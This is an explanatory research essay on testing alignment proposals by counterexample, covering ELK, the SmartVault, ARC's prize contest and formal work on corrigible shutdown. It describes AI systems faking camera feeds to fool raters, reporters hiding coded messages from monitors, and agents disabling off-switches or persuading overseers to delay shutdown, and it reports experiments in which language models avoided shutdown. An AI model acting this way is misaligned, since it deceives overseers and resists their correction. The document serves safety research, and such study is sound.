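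In his simplest example, developers train a model to predict what cameras will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan whose video should get the highest rating. In the failure story, the model understands the world better than the raters do. Some plans take control of the cameras in ways that no rater can detect, and a faked video can look better than any real outcome, so the AI picks one of those plans.

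Christiano then filled in details. Perhaps the AI's job is to design a computing cluster. It changes some configuration files, which opens a security hole that nobody recognises, and sends an innocent-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. The attacker corrupts the benchmarks, so the design gets an excellent score. Christiano saw nothing in this story that contradicted what he knew about the world, so he looked for a better algorithm.

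Sometimes a failure story turns out to be impossible. In *imitative generalisation*, researchers search for a description of the world that people can understand and use to predict the same data as the AI. Christiano imagined an AI that predicts videos by simulating atoms and reading the video data directly off the simulated computer that stores it. People would need all the facts about atoms to match its predictions. Facts about how atoms make up people or diamonds would only make the description longer, so the search would leave them out. But this AI can't exist, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world and would have to simulate itself in full detail. Christiano repaired the story by supposing that the AI reasons less exactly, with concepts that are simpler than atoms but still alien to people. The same difficulty then returned, so imitative generalisation still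 needed work.

If he can't think of a failure story for a whole class of algorithms, he makes the algorithm more specific, because specific algorithms are easier to break. If a precise algorithm still survives, developers should build and test it. If every algorithm fails, he looks for what the failures have in common, which might reveal an assumption about the world that alignment needs. In 2021 he guessed that he had a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that survived. If he found one, he expected to have good arguments for it and some years of failed attempts to break it, but no proof that it was safe.

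### Why nobody can break an empty proposal

Suppose a team proposes that "the model will be honest", and a critic describes a model that lies to its users about a failed experiment. The team can answer that this model isn't honest, so nobody followed the proposal. The same answer works against every other case of dishonesty. Let *F* mean that the developers followed the proposal and *U* that the system is unsafe in the way the proposal was meant to prevent. A counterexample is a possible situation in which

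*F* ∧ *U*

is true. If following the proposal just means ending up with a safe system, *F* implies not-*U*, and no such situation can exist. So the team can't count it as a success that the proposal has survived every objection.

Developers could exactly follow the plan to reward answers that raters believe and still get a model that persuades raters of falsehoods, so *F* and *U* can both be true.

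Many proposals fall between these two, with some content but few details. For these, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) offers a procedure that treats research as a game between a *builder*, who proposes a way to train a model, and a *breaker*, who tries to find a counterexample. The builder can start with an idea as loose as "Maybe we could only label data points we're confident about?" The breaker first tries to defeat every version of the idea at once. If that is difficult, the builder must add details that make the breaker's job easier. A reviewer can therefore reject a vague idea immediately, but only with a counterexample that no choice of details would avoid. Otherwise the reviewer should ask for the details.

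Christiano and colleagues hold the breaker to the same standard. Either player may speak loosely to save time, as mathematicians do when they sketch a proof, but must be able to give a more precise version if asked. "A clever AI would find a way around this" isn't a counterexample until the breaker can describe a way.

### The diamond and the camera

Christiano and colleagues played this game with the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). They imagined the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. Its owner can watch the diamond through a camera but can't operate the machinery, so an AI does. As in Christiano's first failure story, a model called the *predictor* forecasts what the camera will show, and the AI chooses actions whose predicted videos look good to people.

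The AI's plan might let a thief take the diamond and put a fake picture in front of the camera. But to predict that the camera will still show a diamond, the predictor must somehow represent the fake picture. The problem is to get that information out of the system.

The obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Developers would train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it would also answer truthfully in complicated ones.

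To break this strategy, Christiano and colleagues had to specify how the predictor and the people reason. They assumed that both use Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by arrows that show which variables depend on which. A person's network might have a variable for the location of the diamond, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's network might instead have a variable for what occupies each point in space. Training could then produce either of two reporters:

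- The *direct translator* finds the points that the diamond occupies, works out which of the person's categories they belong to, and reports the result.
- The *human simulator* takes the predicted video, works out what a person watching it would believe, and reports that.

They would answer the question about the diamond as follows.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
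|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

Developers can confidently label only the cases in the top two rows, and both reporters get a perfect score on those. Nothing in the proposal explains why training would produce the translator rather than the simulator. Labelling errors would favour the simulator. If people label 10,000 videos and get 20 wrong, a simulator that copies their mistakes matches all 10,000 labels, while a truthful translator matches only 9,980.

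For a case to count, the breaker must argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it has the information to know this. These conditions keep the players from arguing over borderline cases, such as whether a diamond with a chip cut off is still the same diamond.

The builder next proposes having a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the correct labels. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator exploits one of them, while an observer checks three others and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer now gives the wrong answer and loses reward. But the breaker can describe a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all hundred. This reporter would do as well as the translator in training, but it would miss an attack based on physics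 that no human understands.

The builder could then use AI assistants to teach people the physics. The breaker answers that this might take far more computation than training the predictor did. Gradient descent, which trains the predictor by repeatedly adjusting the network's numbers to reduce its errors, may discover things with less computation than any process people can follow. Needing far more computation counts as a failure because Christiano and colleagues want a safe system that can compete with unsafe ones.

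Christiano and colleagues concluded that better training data would probably not be enough and that training would also have to account for how the reporter computes its answers.

### A contest with 197 entries

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited the public to play the builder, offering between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training strategy. This made ELK an unusually large exercise in reviewing alignment proposals. An entry had to survive all the counterexamples already published, so that the breaker "would need to specify something new about the test case", but it didn't have to solve ELK.

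To make this rule usable, ARC listed nine features of a hard case, and an entry had to handle all of them together. For example, people's picture of the world may be much simpler than the predictor's, translating between the two may take an enormous amount of computation, and once someone has tampered with the camera, there may be no later action that reveals it. An entrant could also argue that some features were impossible or inconsistent with each other. Reviewers could then check whether the entry failed in a known case, which is much easier than judging whether the idea is good.

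ARC also required entrants to describe a strategy well enough for ARC to see how to implement it "without wondering if that's really what you meant". Entrants could submit a broad, vague idea only if they supplied a new counterexample that defeated the whole category or paired the idea with one precise version of it. This is a good rule for reviewers elsewhere, because it lets people contribute half-formed ideas without letting them defend a proposal by changing what it means.

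*ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022) reports that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. Karnofsky's entries would have earned $15,000, but he was on ARC's board and couldn't accept a prize. *ELK prize results* (2022) reports that by the end of the contest ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won the $50,000 that ARC had offered for an especially promising new idea or one that took a new idea to break.

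Most entries explored approaches ARC had already considered, and they were more alike than ARC had expected. So ARC could sort about 90% of them into families and answer each family with one or a few counterexamples.

#### The continuous reporter

Sam Marks, who received the largest award of the first round, proposed a reporter whose answers change only slightly when the world changes only slightly. In a hypothetical series of thefts, a robber slides a screen with a fake picture in front of the camera, taking one second the first time and half as long on each later attempt. The tenth attempt takes about two thousandths of a second and is the only one fast enough to fit between two frames of the video.

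The ninth and tenth thefts are almost identical, so the direct translator gives almost the same answer for both. The human simulator reports a theft nine times and then suddenly reports that the diamond is safe, because a person watching the tenth video would see nothing unusual. Let *R*(*s*) be the probability the reporter gives that the diamond is in the room when the predictor's internal state is *s*. Developers could pick two states that are close together, such as *s*₉ and *s*₁₀ for these thefts, and subtract

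|*R*(*s*₉) − *R*(*s*₁₀)|

from the reporter's reward. If the translator gives 0.01 both times, it loses nothing. If the simulator goes from 0.01 to 0.99, it loses 0.98.

The weakness is in the words "close together". Marks's idea concerns small changes in the world, but developers can measure only a proxy, changes in the predictor's state. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its description of the world as sentences. Inserting the word "not" into "the diamond is in the room" barely changes the stored text but reverses its meaning. A truthful reporter would have to reverse its answer and would be penalized for it. The human simulator could avoid the penalty if the predicted video stayed the same.

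Developers might try to make the predictor store its picture of the world in a form that changes smoothly. ARC wasn't sure that such a form always exists. Even if it does, a small change in a ball's speed can greatly change where it is a few seconds later, so a truthful answer can still change abruptly. ARC hadn't found a definition of continuity that favoured the translator in all such cases. The counterexample doesn't address predictors that do store the world smoothly, so the idea may still help with those.

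#### The reporter that helps another AI

The most common idea among prizewinners was to train a reporter that is useful to another AI. This improves on a simpler proposal, in which developers could reward a reporter for varying its answers across videos that look the same, because the translator's answers vary with hidden events while the human simulator's do not. But a reporter can also vary its answers by using the predictor's state to pick at random among the hidden events that would fit the video.

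Random answers shouldn't be useful, so many entrants proposed rewarding the reporter for useful answers. A helper AI would use the answers for some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state or defending the vault's sensors. The better the helper did, the more reward the reporter would get.

ARC replied that the reporter could send the helper a code. If "Yes" stands for 0 and "Yes, it is" stands for 1, twenty answers can carry any one of about a million (2^20) messages, whether or not the answers are true. ARC thought that a reporter could nearly always do something like this, so it gave entries that failed this way only an honourable mention.

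Better entries allowed only short, fixed answers and checked that they were consistent with each other. To find a counterexample to these entries, ARC had to assume that the reporter could hide its code in its choice of a consistent but false story. The reporter might use facts that can't be determined from the video, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Developers can avoid questions about the moon, but where tampering is possible, many relevant facts can't be determined from the video either, including whether any tampering took place. ARC wasn't sure that a reporter could always hide its code this way with a reasonable amount of computation. Because the counterexample needed this extra pessimistic assumption, ARC gave these entries full prizes.

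Both versions failed, but the improved one showed that a successful attack would now require a certain kind of code. An engineer could try to find out how hard such a code is to learn.

#### Two stubs

One participant had sent ARC two sketches, which he called hand-wavy "stub" proposals. They didn't qualify, and he posted them under the announcement so that ARC could explain why.

One proposal was to reward the predictor for using concepts that people recognise. For example, it would score higher if people studying its "digital brain" found parts that corresponded to diamonds, robbers and sensors. Cotra answered that an existing counterexample covered this, because the best way to predict the world might use concepts that people can't understand. A predictor restricted to familiar concepts could then be less capable than its unsafe competitors. The participant objected that any method of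 pushing the reporter towards the truth also makes training more expensive. Xu explained that ARC treats the two differently because the added expense could be relatively small. If training the reporter costs 10% as much as training the predictor, doubling the reporter's cost raises the total from 110% to 120% of the predictor's cost. Restricting the predictor's concepts could be a much greater handicap.

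Christiano thought the result would depend on exactly what the developers rewarded. If they rewarded parts that people found interesting, they would get parts designed to look interesting. Rewarding only parts that play a real role in the predictor's calculations would be better, but nobody had a suitable definition of such a role. The proposal might work if researchers became very good at understanding networks, but then its success would be due mostly to that progress. If the plan relied on researchers thinking of something clever, the counterexample would be a case in which they failed to do so.

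Christiano's reply is a good model for reviewers. Each concrete version of the stub had a specific problem, and the only version without one left a step unspecified. He didn't call the idea worthless, and he offered to discuss concrete proposals along the same lines.

The other stub had the AI build a "mini-model", a small copy that does the same tasks. The participant hoped that a human simulator would produce a bad copy and lose reward, because a person's reasoning should be hard to imitate in a small model. He admitted that it might not be so hard. ARC's list of features already included cases in which simulating a person is simpler and faster than translating, and a small simulator could do better than a small translator in those cases. To qualify, the participant would have had to show that such cases can't occur or propose a design that worked in them.

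### What a counterexample proves

ARC, which ran the contest, admitted that it had made "many fuzzy judgment calls", applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and surely made mistakes that it didn't have time to correct. It warned people not to read the lack of a prize as a consistent sign of an idea's value.

The entry rule caused some difficulties. Several entrants wanted to penalise a reporter for using too many parts of the predictor. ARC broke some versions with a counterexample that was technically new but had the same structure as a published one, and was unsure whether these entries deserved prizes. The rule also tests an idea against a list of known objections rather than measuring how well it would work. An entry passes if defeating it takes a new counterexample, even an obvious one, while an idea that would work in nearly every realistic system fails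 if it can't handle a case on the list.

Many people also object that the cases are unrealistic, because no large neural network reasons with one tidy Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues agree that a real system would be messy, but argue that it would probably do something similar at least some of the time. They also find it odd to expect a method to fail on a simple system and work on a complicated one. Christiano said he had seen no alignment scheme that depended on the model being complicated. These arguments are a reason to start with simple cases, but they don't show that a particular failure will happen.

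The alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris explained in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) that people assume the worst for different reasons, and that their reason should determine how they respond when someone calls their scenario far-fetched. A cryptographer assumes that someone reads every message, without believing it, because a method that works under that assumption will also work under easier conditions. But someone who assumes the worst because an opponent is looking for weaknesses does expect bad outcomes, even if they are a small share of the possible ones.

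The SmartVault shows why the difference matters. Suppose one plan in a million fakes the camera picture, and its video looks better than any other. If the AI chose plans at random, it would pick this one once in a million times. But the AI searches for the plan with the best-looking video, so a thorough search will pick the fake every time.

Training a reporter is different because gradient descent isn't trying to deceive anyone. If half of the reporters that training might produce are direct translators, and all are equally likely, the developers have a 50% chance of getting one. Shlegeris concluded that the frequency of bad models matters here, not just whether they exist. He noticed only days before publishing the post that he had been confusing the two situations himself.

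A reviewer who finds a possible human simulator has refuted the claim that the training always works. Refuting the claim that it usually works also requires evidence about which reporter training tends to produce. Christiano and colleagues require training that always works because they fear that a method could work on today's systems and fail soon after AI surpasses people, when developers might have little time to replace it.

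The demand also helps researchers discover their mistakes sooner. Karnofsky argued in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) that alignment theorists can easily spend years on "fake progress", writing down insights that seem important, because they get no feedback when they're wrong. If one conceivable failure is enough to reject an idea, they find out within days. But they may also reject ideas that would have worked in practice. A reviewer should therefore record which case ruled out an idea, so that the idea can be reconsidered if someone later shows that the case can't occur.

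### Soares's objection

In 2022 Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that almost the whole field was avoiding the hard part of alignment. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will suddenly extend far beyond what it learned in training, while its good behaviour won't. He calls this a "sharp left turn". He thought ELK was one of the plans that failed to deal with it.

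He gave two reasons. First, the new abilities might not come from gradient descent, just as humanity's technology came from culture and not from changes in our genes, so developers who found bad behaviour might not be able to train it away quickly enough. Second, the AI's concepts might change so fast that the reporter could no longer read them. Soares compared this to scanning the brains of mammals as they evolved. The scans might explain vision very well and still be useless once one species invented language and abstract mathematics. To keep up, the reporter would have to make the same leap in ability as the AI, and developers would then need a way to keep the reporter truthful.

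Christiano replied that this was too vague to help. He listed four ways an AI might gain abilities without gradient descent: it might search for good ideas internally, useful patterns of thought might spread within it by a kind of natural selection, it might learn to think better, or it might invent new algorithms. He thought some of these were real problems, but he could find none that defeated the approach. Developers would update the reporter at every step of the predictor's training, so it wouldn't be a separate AI that had to decode an alien mind from scratch. Christiano asked Soares to describe what the AI would be computing when the reporter failed. He thought Soares's point about changing concepts, as it stood, amounted only to the claim that ELK might be impossible to solve.

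John Wentworth, another researcher, asked whether Christiano was just assuming that finding a faithful concrete version of the problem isn't the hard part. He worried that people who look for failures they can describe will systematically miss the ones they haven't thought of. Christiano answered that by "concrete" he meant that a critic should be able to give examples of the difficulty and show how it defeats particular approaches, not that the the difficulty had to be stated formally. He would have taken the sharp left turn more seriously if people had noticed it as a pattern in many failed proposals, but the existing proposals all failed for simpler reasons.

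Christiano made the stronger argument about ELK, because he named specific ways an AI might gain abilities and nobody showed that one of them would defeat the approach. He was holding Soares to the rule he applies to himself as a breaker. But a vague objection can still be right, and Wentworth's worry applies to every search of this kind. If reviewers find no counterexample, how reassuring that is depends on how wide a range of cases they considered. They can widen the range by asking proposers what their system could learn after training ends, and whether the safety argument still covers it.

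A member of the ELK team also said that ELK was only ever meant to supply one part of a solution to the sharp left turn. ELK remained unsolved after the contest, and the Alignment Research Center turned to the mathematics of estimating quantities from incomplete arguments. That work later led to the Matching Sampling Principle.

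## Writing the requirements as mathematics

People can agree on a list of requirements for years without noticing that they conflict. Once someone writes the list as mathematics, researchers can look for a design that satisfies it or a proof that none exists. Researchers have been doing this for corrigibility since 2015, starting with the modest-sounding requirement that an agent let people switch it off.

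### Five requirements for a shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, described a corrigible system as one that tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, it repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and it preserves the programmers' control when it builds new systems or changes itself. They thought this would be hard because an agent with mistaken goals would expect to achieve those goals less well if anyone corrected it.

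They then worked on a much smaller problem. An agent takes an action, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent sees what they did and acts again. It chooses by a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and takes the action with the highest expected number. The programmers have a function *N* for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and a function *S* that rewards shutting down. They want to combine these into a single function *U* that meets five requirements:

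1. If someone presses the button, *U* gives the agent an incentive to shut down.
2. *U* gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. *U* gives it no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. *U* gives it an incentive to build other agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises *N*.

Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 from normal operation and 4 from shutdown. The programmers press the button with probability ½, and disabling it reduces the agent's utility by 1. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7. If it disables the button, it gets 10 − 1 = 9, so it disables the button and violates requirement 2.

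Making shutdown more attractive creates the opposite problem, an incentive to cause it. If shutdown is worth 14 and pressing the button subtracts 1, an agent that can press it gets 13 by doing so and only 12 by leaving it alone. An agent that couldn't reach the button might do something harmful to make the programmers press it. Making shutdown and continued operation both worth 10 would remove both incentives, but only until the agent's prospects changed. If the agent won the lottery, continued operation would be worth more, and it would again have a reason to avoid shutdown.

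Soares and colleagues also considered penalizing the agent for deception and for blocking the button. They rejected this because the agent would still have a reason to look for ways to mislead people that the penalty's definition of deception didn't cover. They compared adding these penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had proposed a correction that keeps the two values equal as circumstances change. If nobody presses the button, *U* equals *N*. After a press, *U* equals *S* plus a correction *f*, which depends on the agent's earlier action *a*:

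*f*(*a*) = E[*N* | no press, *a*] − E[*S* | press, *a*],

where E means the expected value. In the example *f* is 10 − 4 = 6, so shutdown is also worth 10. Leaving the button alone now gives 10 and disabling it gives 9, so the agent leaves it alone. It still shuts down after a press, because by then the correction is a fixed amount and only *S* depends on what it does next. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent won't pay any cost in *N*, however small, to change the probability of a press.

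The agent has no incentive to keep the button working either. If the button breaks and repairing it lowers utility by 0.01, repairing it is worth 9.99 and leaving it broken is worth 10. The same happens when the agent builds other machines. Suppose it is writing software for construction equipment, and making the equipment stop when someone presses the button would lower utility by 0.01. Without that feature, a shutdown would be a disaster, worth −1,000 under *S*. But the correction would rise from 6 to 1,010, so the agent would still count shutdown as worth 10 and would leave the feature out. This violates requirement 4.

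The correction can also make an agent shut itself down. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the expected value of *N* given no press would be 10. The correction would make a press worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm and violates requirement 3. If somebody else had built an arm that pressed the button on heads, the agent would want to remove it, which violates requirement 2.

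Soares and colleagues noticed a tension between requirements 4 and 5. Equipment that obeys a shutdown command takes effort to build, and an agent that otherwise maximises *N* has no reason to make that effort. The word "otherwise" in the English version had hidden the question of how much an agent should sacrifice to stay correctable. Demanding obedience "at all costs" wouldn't answer it, because an agent might then waste valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down.

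The name "utility indifference" can refer to the goal or to the formula. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes research that aims for an AI that wants to preserve its switch and wants neither to prevent nor to cause a press. The 2015 formula doesn't make an AI want to preserve its switch. A proposal that relies on "utility indifference" to preserve a switch has therefore named a goal, and a reviewer should ask for the formula.

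The details of the formula matter too. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), by Ryan Carey, examines a naive version that gives the agent a reward equal to what it would expect to receive once it had reached the button. If that reward is 5 and a detour around the button is worth 8, the agent takes the detour.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) lists conditions under which utility indifference does work. The human has to stay vigilant and remain able to shut down the agent and any subagents, the agent has to treat every instruction as possible, and caution must have no downside. These are the kind of domain assumptions Zave and Jackson wanted engineers to state. The condition about subagents assumes much of what requirement 4 was supposed to ensure.

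The five requirements have become a standard checklist. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) restates them and notes that the 2015 designs fail the fourth. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for converting any goal into one that meets all but the fourth, and an extension to cover that one.

### The off-switch game

"The Off-Switch Game" (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, instead models a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing for certain what that utility is. The robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

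Suppose the robot thinks its action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 6 − 4 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a person who knows what they want will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, if *V* is the unknown value of the action,

E[max(*V*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*V*], 0),

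so a robot that trusts the person's judgment never loses by waiting. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, and the robot still prefers it as long as *e* is below 0.4.

Unlike the agent with utility indifference, this robot has a reason to keep its switch working. But *Corrigibility Transformation* points out that the robot must already be trying to maximise a human's utility, and getting an AI to do that is a difficult open problem. Soares and colleagues raised a similar objection in 2015. They imagined an agent that is uncertain how to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people.

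Carey showed with small formal examples that a programming error in the robot's model can remove its reason to obey. Suppose an action is really worth −10, but the programmers have mistakenly told the robot that it is equally likely to be worth 2 or 10. The robot expects 6 from acting. Because both values are positive, it treats any attempt to switch it off as a mistake. If it expects people to make such mistakes 5% of the time, waiting is worth only 5.7, so it would rather disable the switch. Carey suggested looking for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module is correct.

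The philosopher Sven Neth made a related point in "Off-Switching Not Guaranteed" (2025). An agent might not value the information it would get by waiting, or might not be certain that people's decisions would reveal what they prefer.

### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asked which agents would interfere with a shutdown button. His agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. He assumed the following:

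- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It would rather have a higher chance of an outcome it prefers.
- If it is indifferent between two outcomes, it doesn't mind shifting probability from one to the other.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button.

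Thornley proved that such an agent will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what happens when the button isn't pressed, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers shutdown. It reliably leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between the two.

He then showed that useful agents will seldom lack a preference. His argument assumes that preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or considers them exactly equal. For example, an agent might discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and always prefer more facts when the length is the same. There are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent considers a short life with three facts equal to a long life with two, it must prefer a long life with three facts to that same short life. Each short life can therefore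 equal at most one long life, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

Thornley's last theorem shows that more patient agents will make larger sacrifices to avoid shutdown, and people generally want patient agents. For example, suppose an agent prefers discovering three facts today and seven tomorrow to discovering four on each day, and prefers four on each day to four today followed by shutdown. By transitivity, it prefers three today and seven tomorrow to four today followed by shutdown, so it would give up a fact today to avoid being shut down tomorrow.

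These results narrow the search for a solution, because any agent that reliably leaves its button alone must violate at least one of the conditions. Thornley doubts that developers can rely on training agents to dislike manipulating the button, since "button manipulation" is a complicated concept and nobody can yet check how well an agent has learned it. An agent that couldn't think one step ahead would be of little use. He saw more promise in giving up Completeness.

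In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) accepts Thornley's proof but disputes what it implies about catastrophes. The theorem describes an agent before anyone has asked it to stop. Thorstad compares this to his dog, which prefers to eat something disgusting from the ground but prefers to drop it when told to. A request to shut down also gives an agent information. Suppose an agent values continuing at 10 if there is no disaster and −100 if there is one, and values shutting down at 4. If it believes the chance of disaster is 1%, the expected value of continuing is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, so it prefers to continue. If an urgent warning raises its estimate to 20%, the expected value falls to 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so it prefers to shut down.

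Thorstad also thinks that an agent that cares about human preferences would mind disobeying a request, which violates Thornley's last condition. Someone who uses the theorem to predict catastrophe therefore has to argue separately that future agents will be badly mistaken about human preferences or won't care about them. This is a fair criticism of that prediction. But Thorstad's argument resembles the off-switch game's and depends on the agent having roughly the right values. Thornley wants a safeguard for agents that lack those values, and a safeguard can be worth having even if such agents are unlikely.

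Experiments on language models don't settle the dispute. Thorstad discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the experimenters told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting when told that they could comply by continuing to request problems. Unclear instructions could therefore have caused much of the behaviour, and none of the tasks involved serious harm.

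### Agents with no preference about when they stop

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes giving up completeness. A *trajectory* is an agent's whole sequence of states and actions up to shutdown, and Thornley wants agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. For example, an agent that makes money for its user would rather earn £200 than £100 before shutting down on Friday. But it would have no preference between earning £100 before shutting down on Friday and earning £200 before shutting down on Sunday, even if the second amount were raised to £1 million.

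Thornley gives an everyday example of this pattern, which can seem incoherent. Somebody may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Giving each flavour a single number can't represent those choices. Critics object that an agent with incomplete preferences could make a series of trades and end up paying for something it could have had for free. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it.

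He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Developers can therefore train for POST. They can measure the length of a trajectory with a clock, whereas deciding whether an agent has "resisted shutdown" takes complicated human judgments, since an agent may postpone shutdown by manipulating a user or by doing good work.

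Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, devised the training method. An agent moves around a small grid collecting coins, and can press a button that delays the end of the game. It plays many rounds in the same grid without remembering earlier rounds. The reward for a coin worth *c* is

λ^(*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, *i* is the number of the round, *k* is the number of possible game lengths, *n* is how often the agent has already chosen the current length, and *m* is the most it could collect in a game of that length.

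Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long game in the first two rounds. In round three, another long game multiplies its reward by 0.9^(2 − 1) = 0.9, while a short one multiplies it by 0.9^(0 − 1) ≈ 1.11, so the agent earns more by varying the length. But it can't remember which length it chose last, so it can't alternate deliberately and has to choose at random. Dividing by *m* makes the best short game and the best long game earn the same reward before the λ adjustment. Thornley and colleagues proved that the best policy under this reward chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible in whichever game it chooses.

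An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would still be dangerous. Thornley argues that agents in the real world would behave differently, because their actions there change the probabilities of different lengths instead of selecting one. He proves that POST, with some further conditions, implies that an agent won't pay to shift those probabilities. Consider these two options:

| | Chance of a short life | Score if short | Score if long | Expected score |
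|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the overseer alone | 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Persuade the overseer to delay shutdown | 10% | 4 | 9 | 8.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score persuades the overseer. Thornley's agent compares the scores for each length separately, and it leaves the overseer alone because persuasion lowers the score by a point at both lengths.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on neural networks. On new grids, networks trained with this reward collected about 74% of the coins available for the length they had chosen, compared with 67% and 64% for networks trained ordinarily with the same two algorithms. The networks trained with this reward also varied the length of their games, which the ordinary networks never did. Cullen and colleagues then trained a small language model and gave it written scenarios in which it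 could influence a human overseer to gain more time. It did so in 47% of them, compared with 91% for a model trained ordinarily. But each scenario offered only two options, so a model that had merely learned to answer at random would have scored about 50%.

*Towards shutdownable agents*, a newer write-up of the project, gives better evidence. The researchers trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to choose between short and long tasks, then tested them on choices like the one in the table. Qwen's average probability of accepting a lower score to influence shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Random answers would have moved both figures towards 0.5. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when this would have improved its score for every length, so it had learned something broader than the intended rule. Both models were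 tested only on multiple-choice questions about shutdown, not in an actual shutdown.

Thorstad objects that the method makes agents less useful. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 1,000. An ordinary agent learns to choose the long game, while the POST agent chooses each half the time and collects 500.5 coins on average. It still gets a perfect score for "usefulness", because Cullen and colleagues compare its coins only with the most available in a game of the length it chose. They acknowledge that this isn't what the word ordinarily means. Thornley expects a deployed agent to act like someone who is certain they can't affect when they will die, and such a person can still work hard. Cullen and colleagues have yet to test whether his agents would do the same.

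His formula for choices under uncertainty has another drawback. It adds up an option's utilities for each possible length and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose an agent has a 99.9% chance of stopping tonight. One plan is worth 5 if it stops tonight and 100 if it doesn't, and another is worth 50 either way. The first plan scores higher under the formula, 105 to 100, though its expected value is only about 5. Developers could give unlikely lengths less weight, but they would have to choose the weights in advance.

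The problem of subagents has also returned. In the discussion of the newer write-up, one of the researchers conceded that POST alone gives no guarantee, because a POST agent will build another agent if doing so looks worthwhile for every possible length. The researcher expects exact copies to inherit the same lack of preference, and thinks a POST agent wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was building, so people would probably notice. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on people watching, which the fourth requirement of 2015 did not.

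### Ranking the requirements

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the single utility function with five, which score deference to people, preserving access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact on the world, and success at the task. Nayebi weights them so that no gain on a lower-ranked function can make up for a loss on a higher one. For example, if an agent loses 1,000 points by disobeying and the other four functions together can never add more than 100, disobeying always lowers its total score. This works only because the task reward has an upper limit, which Balogh also found necessary for a fixed penalty.

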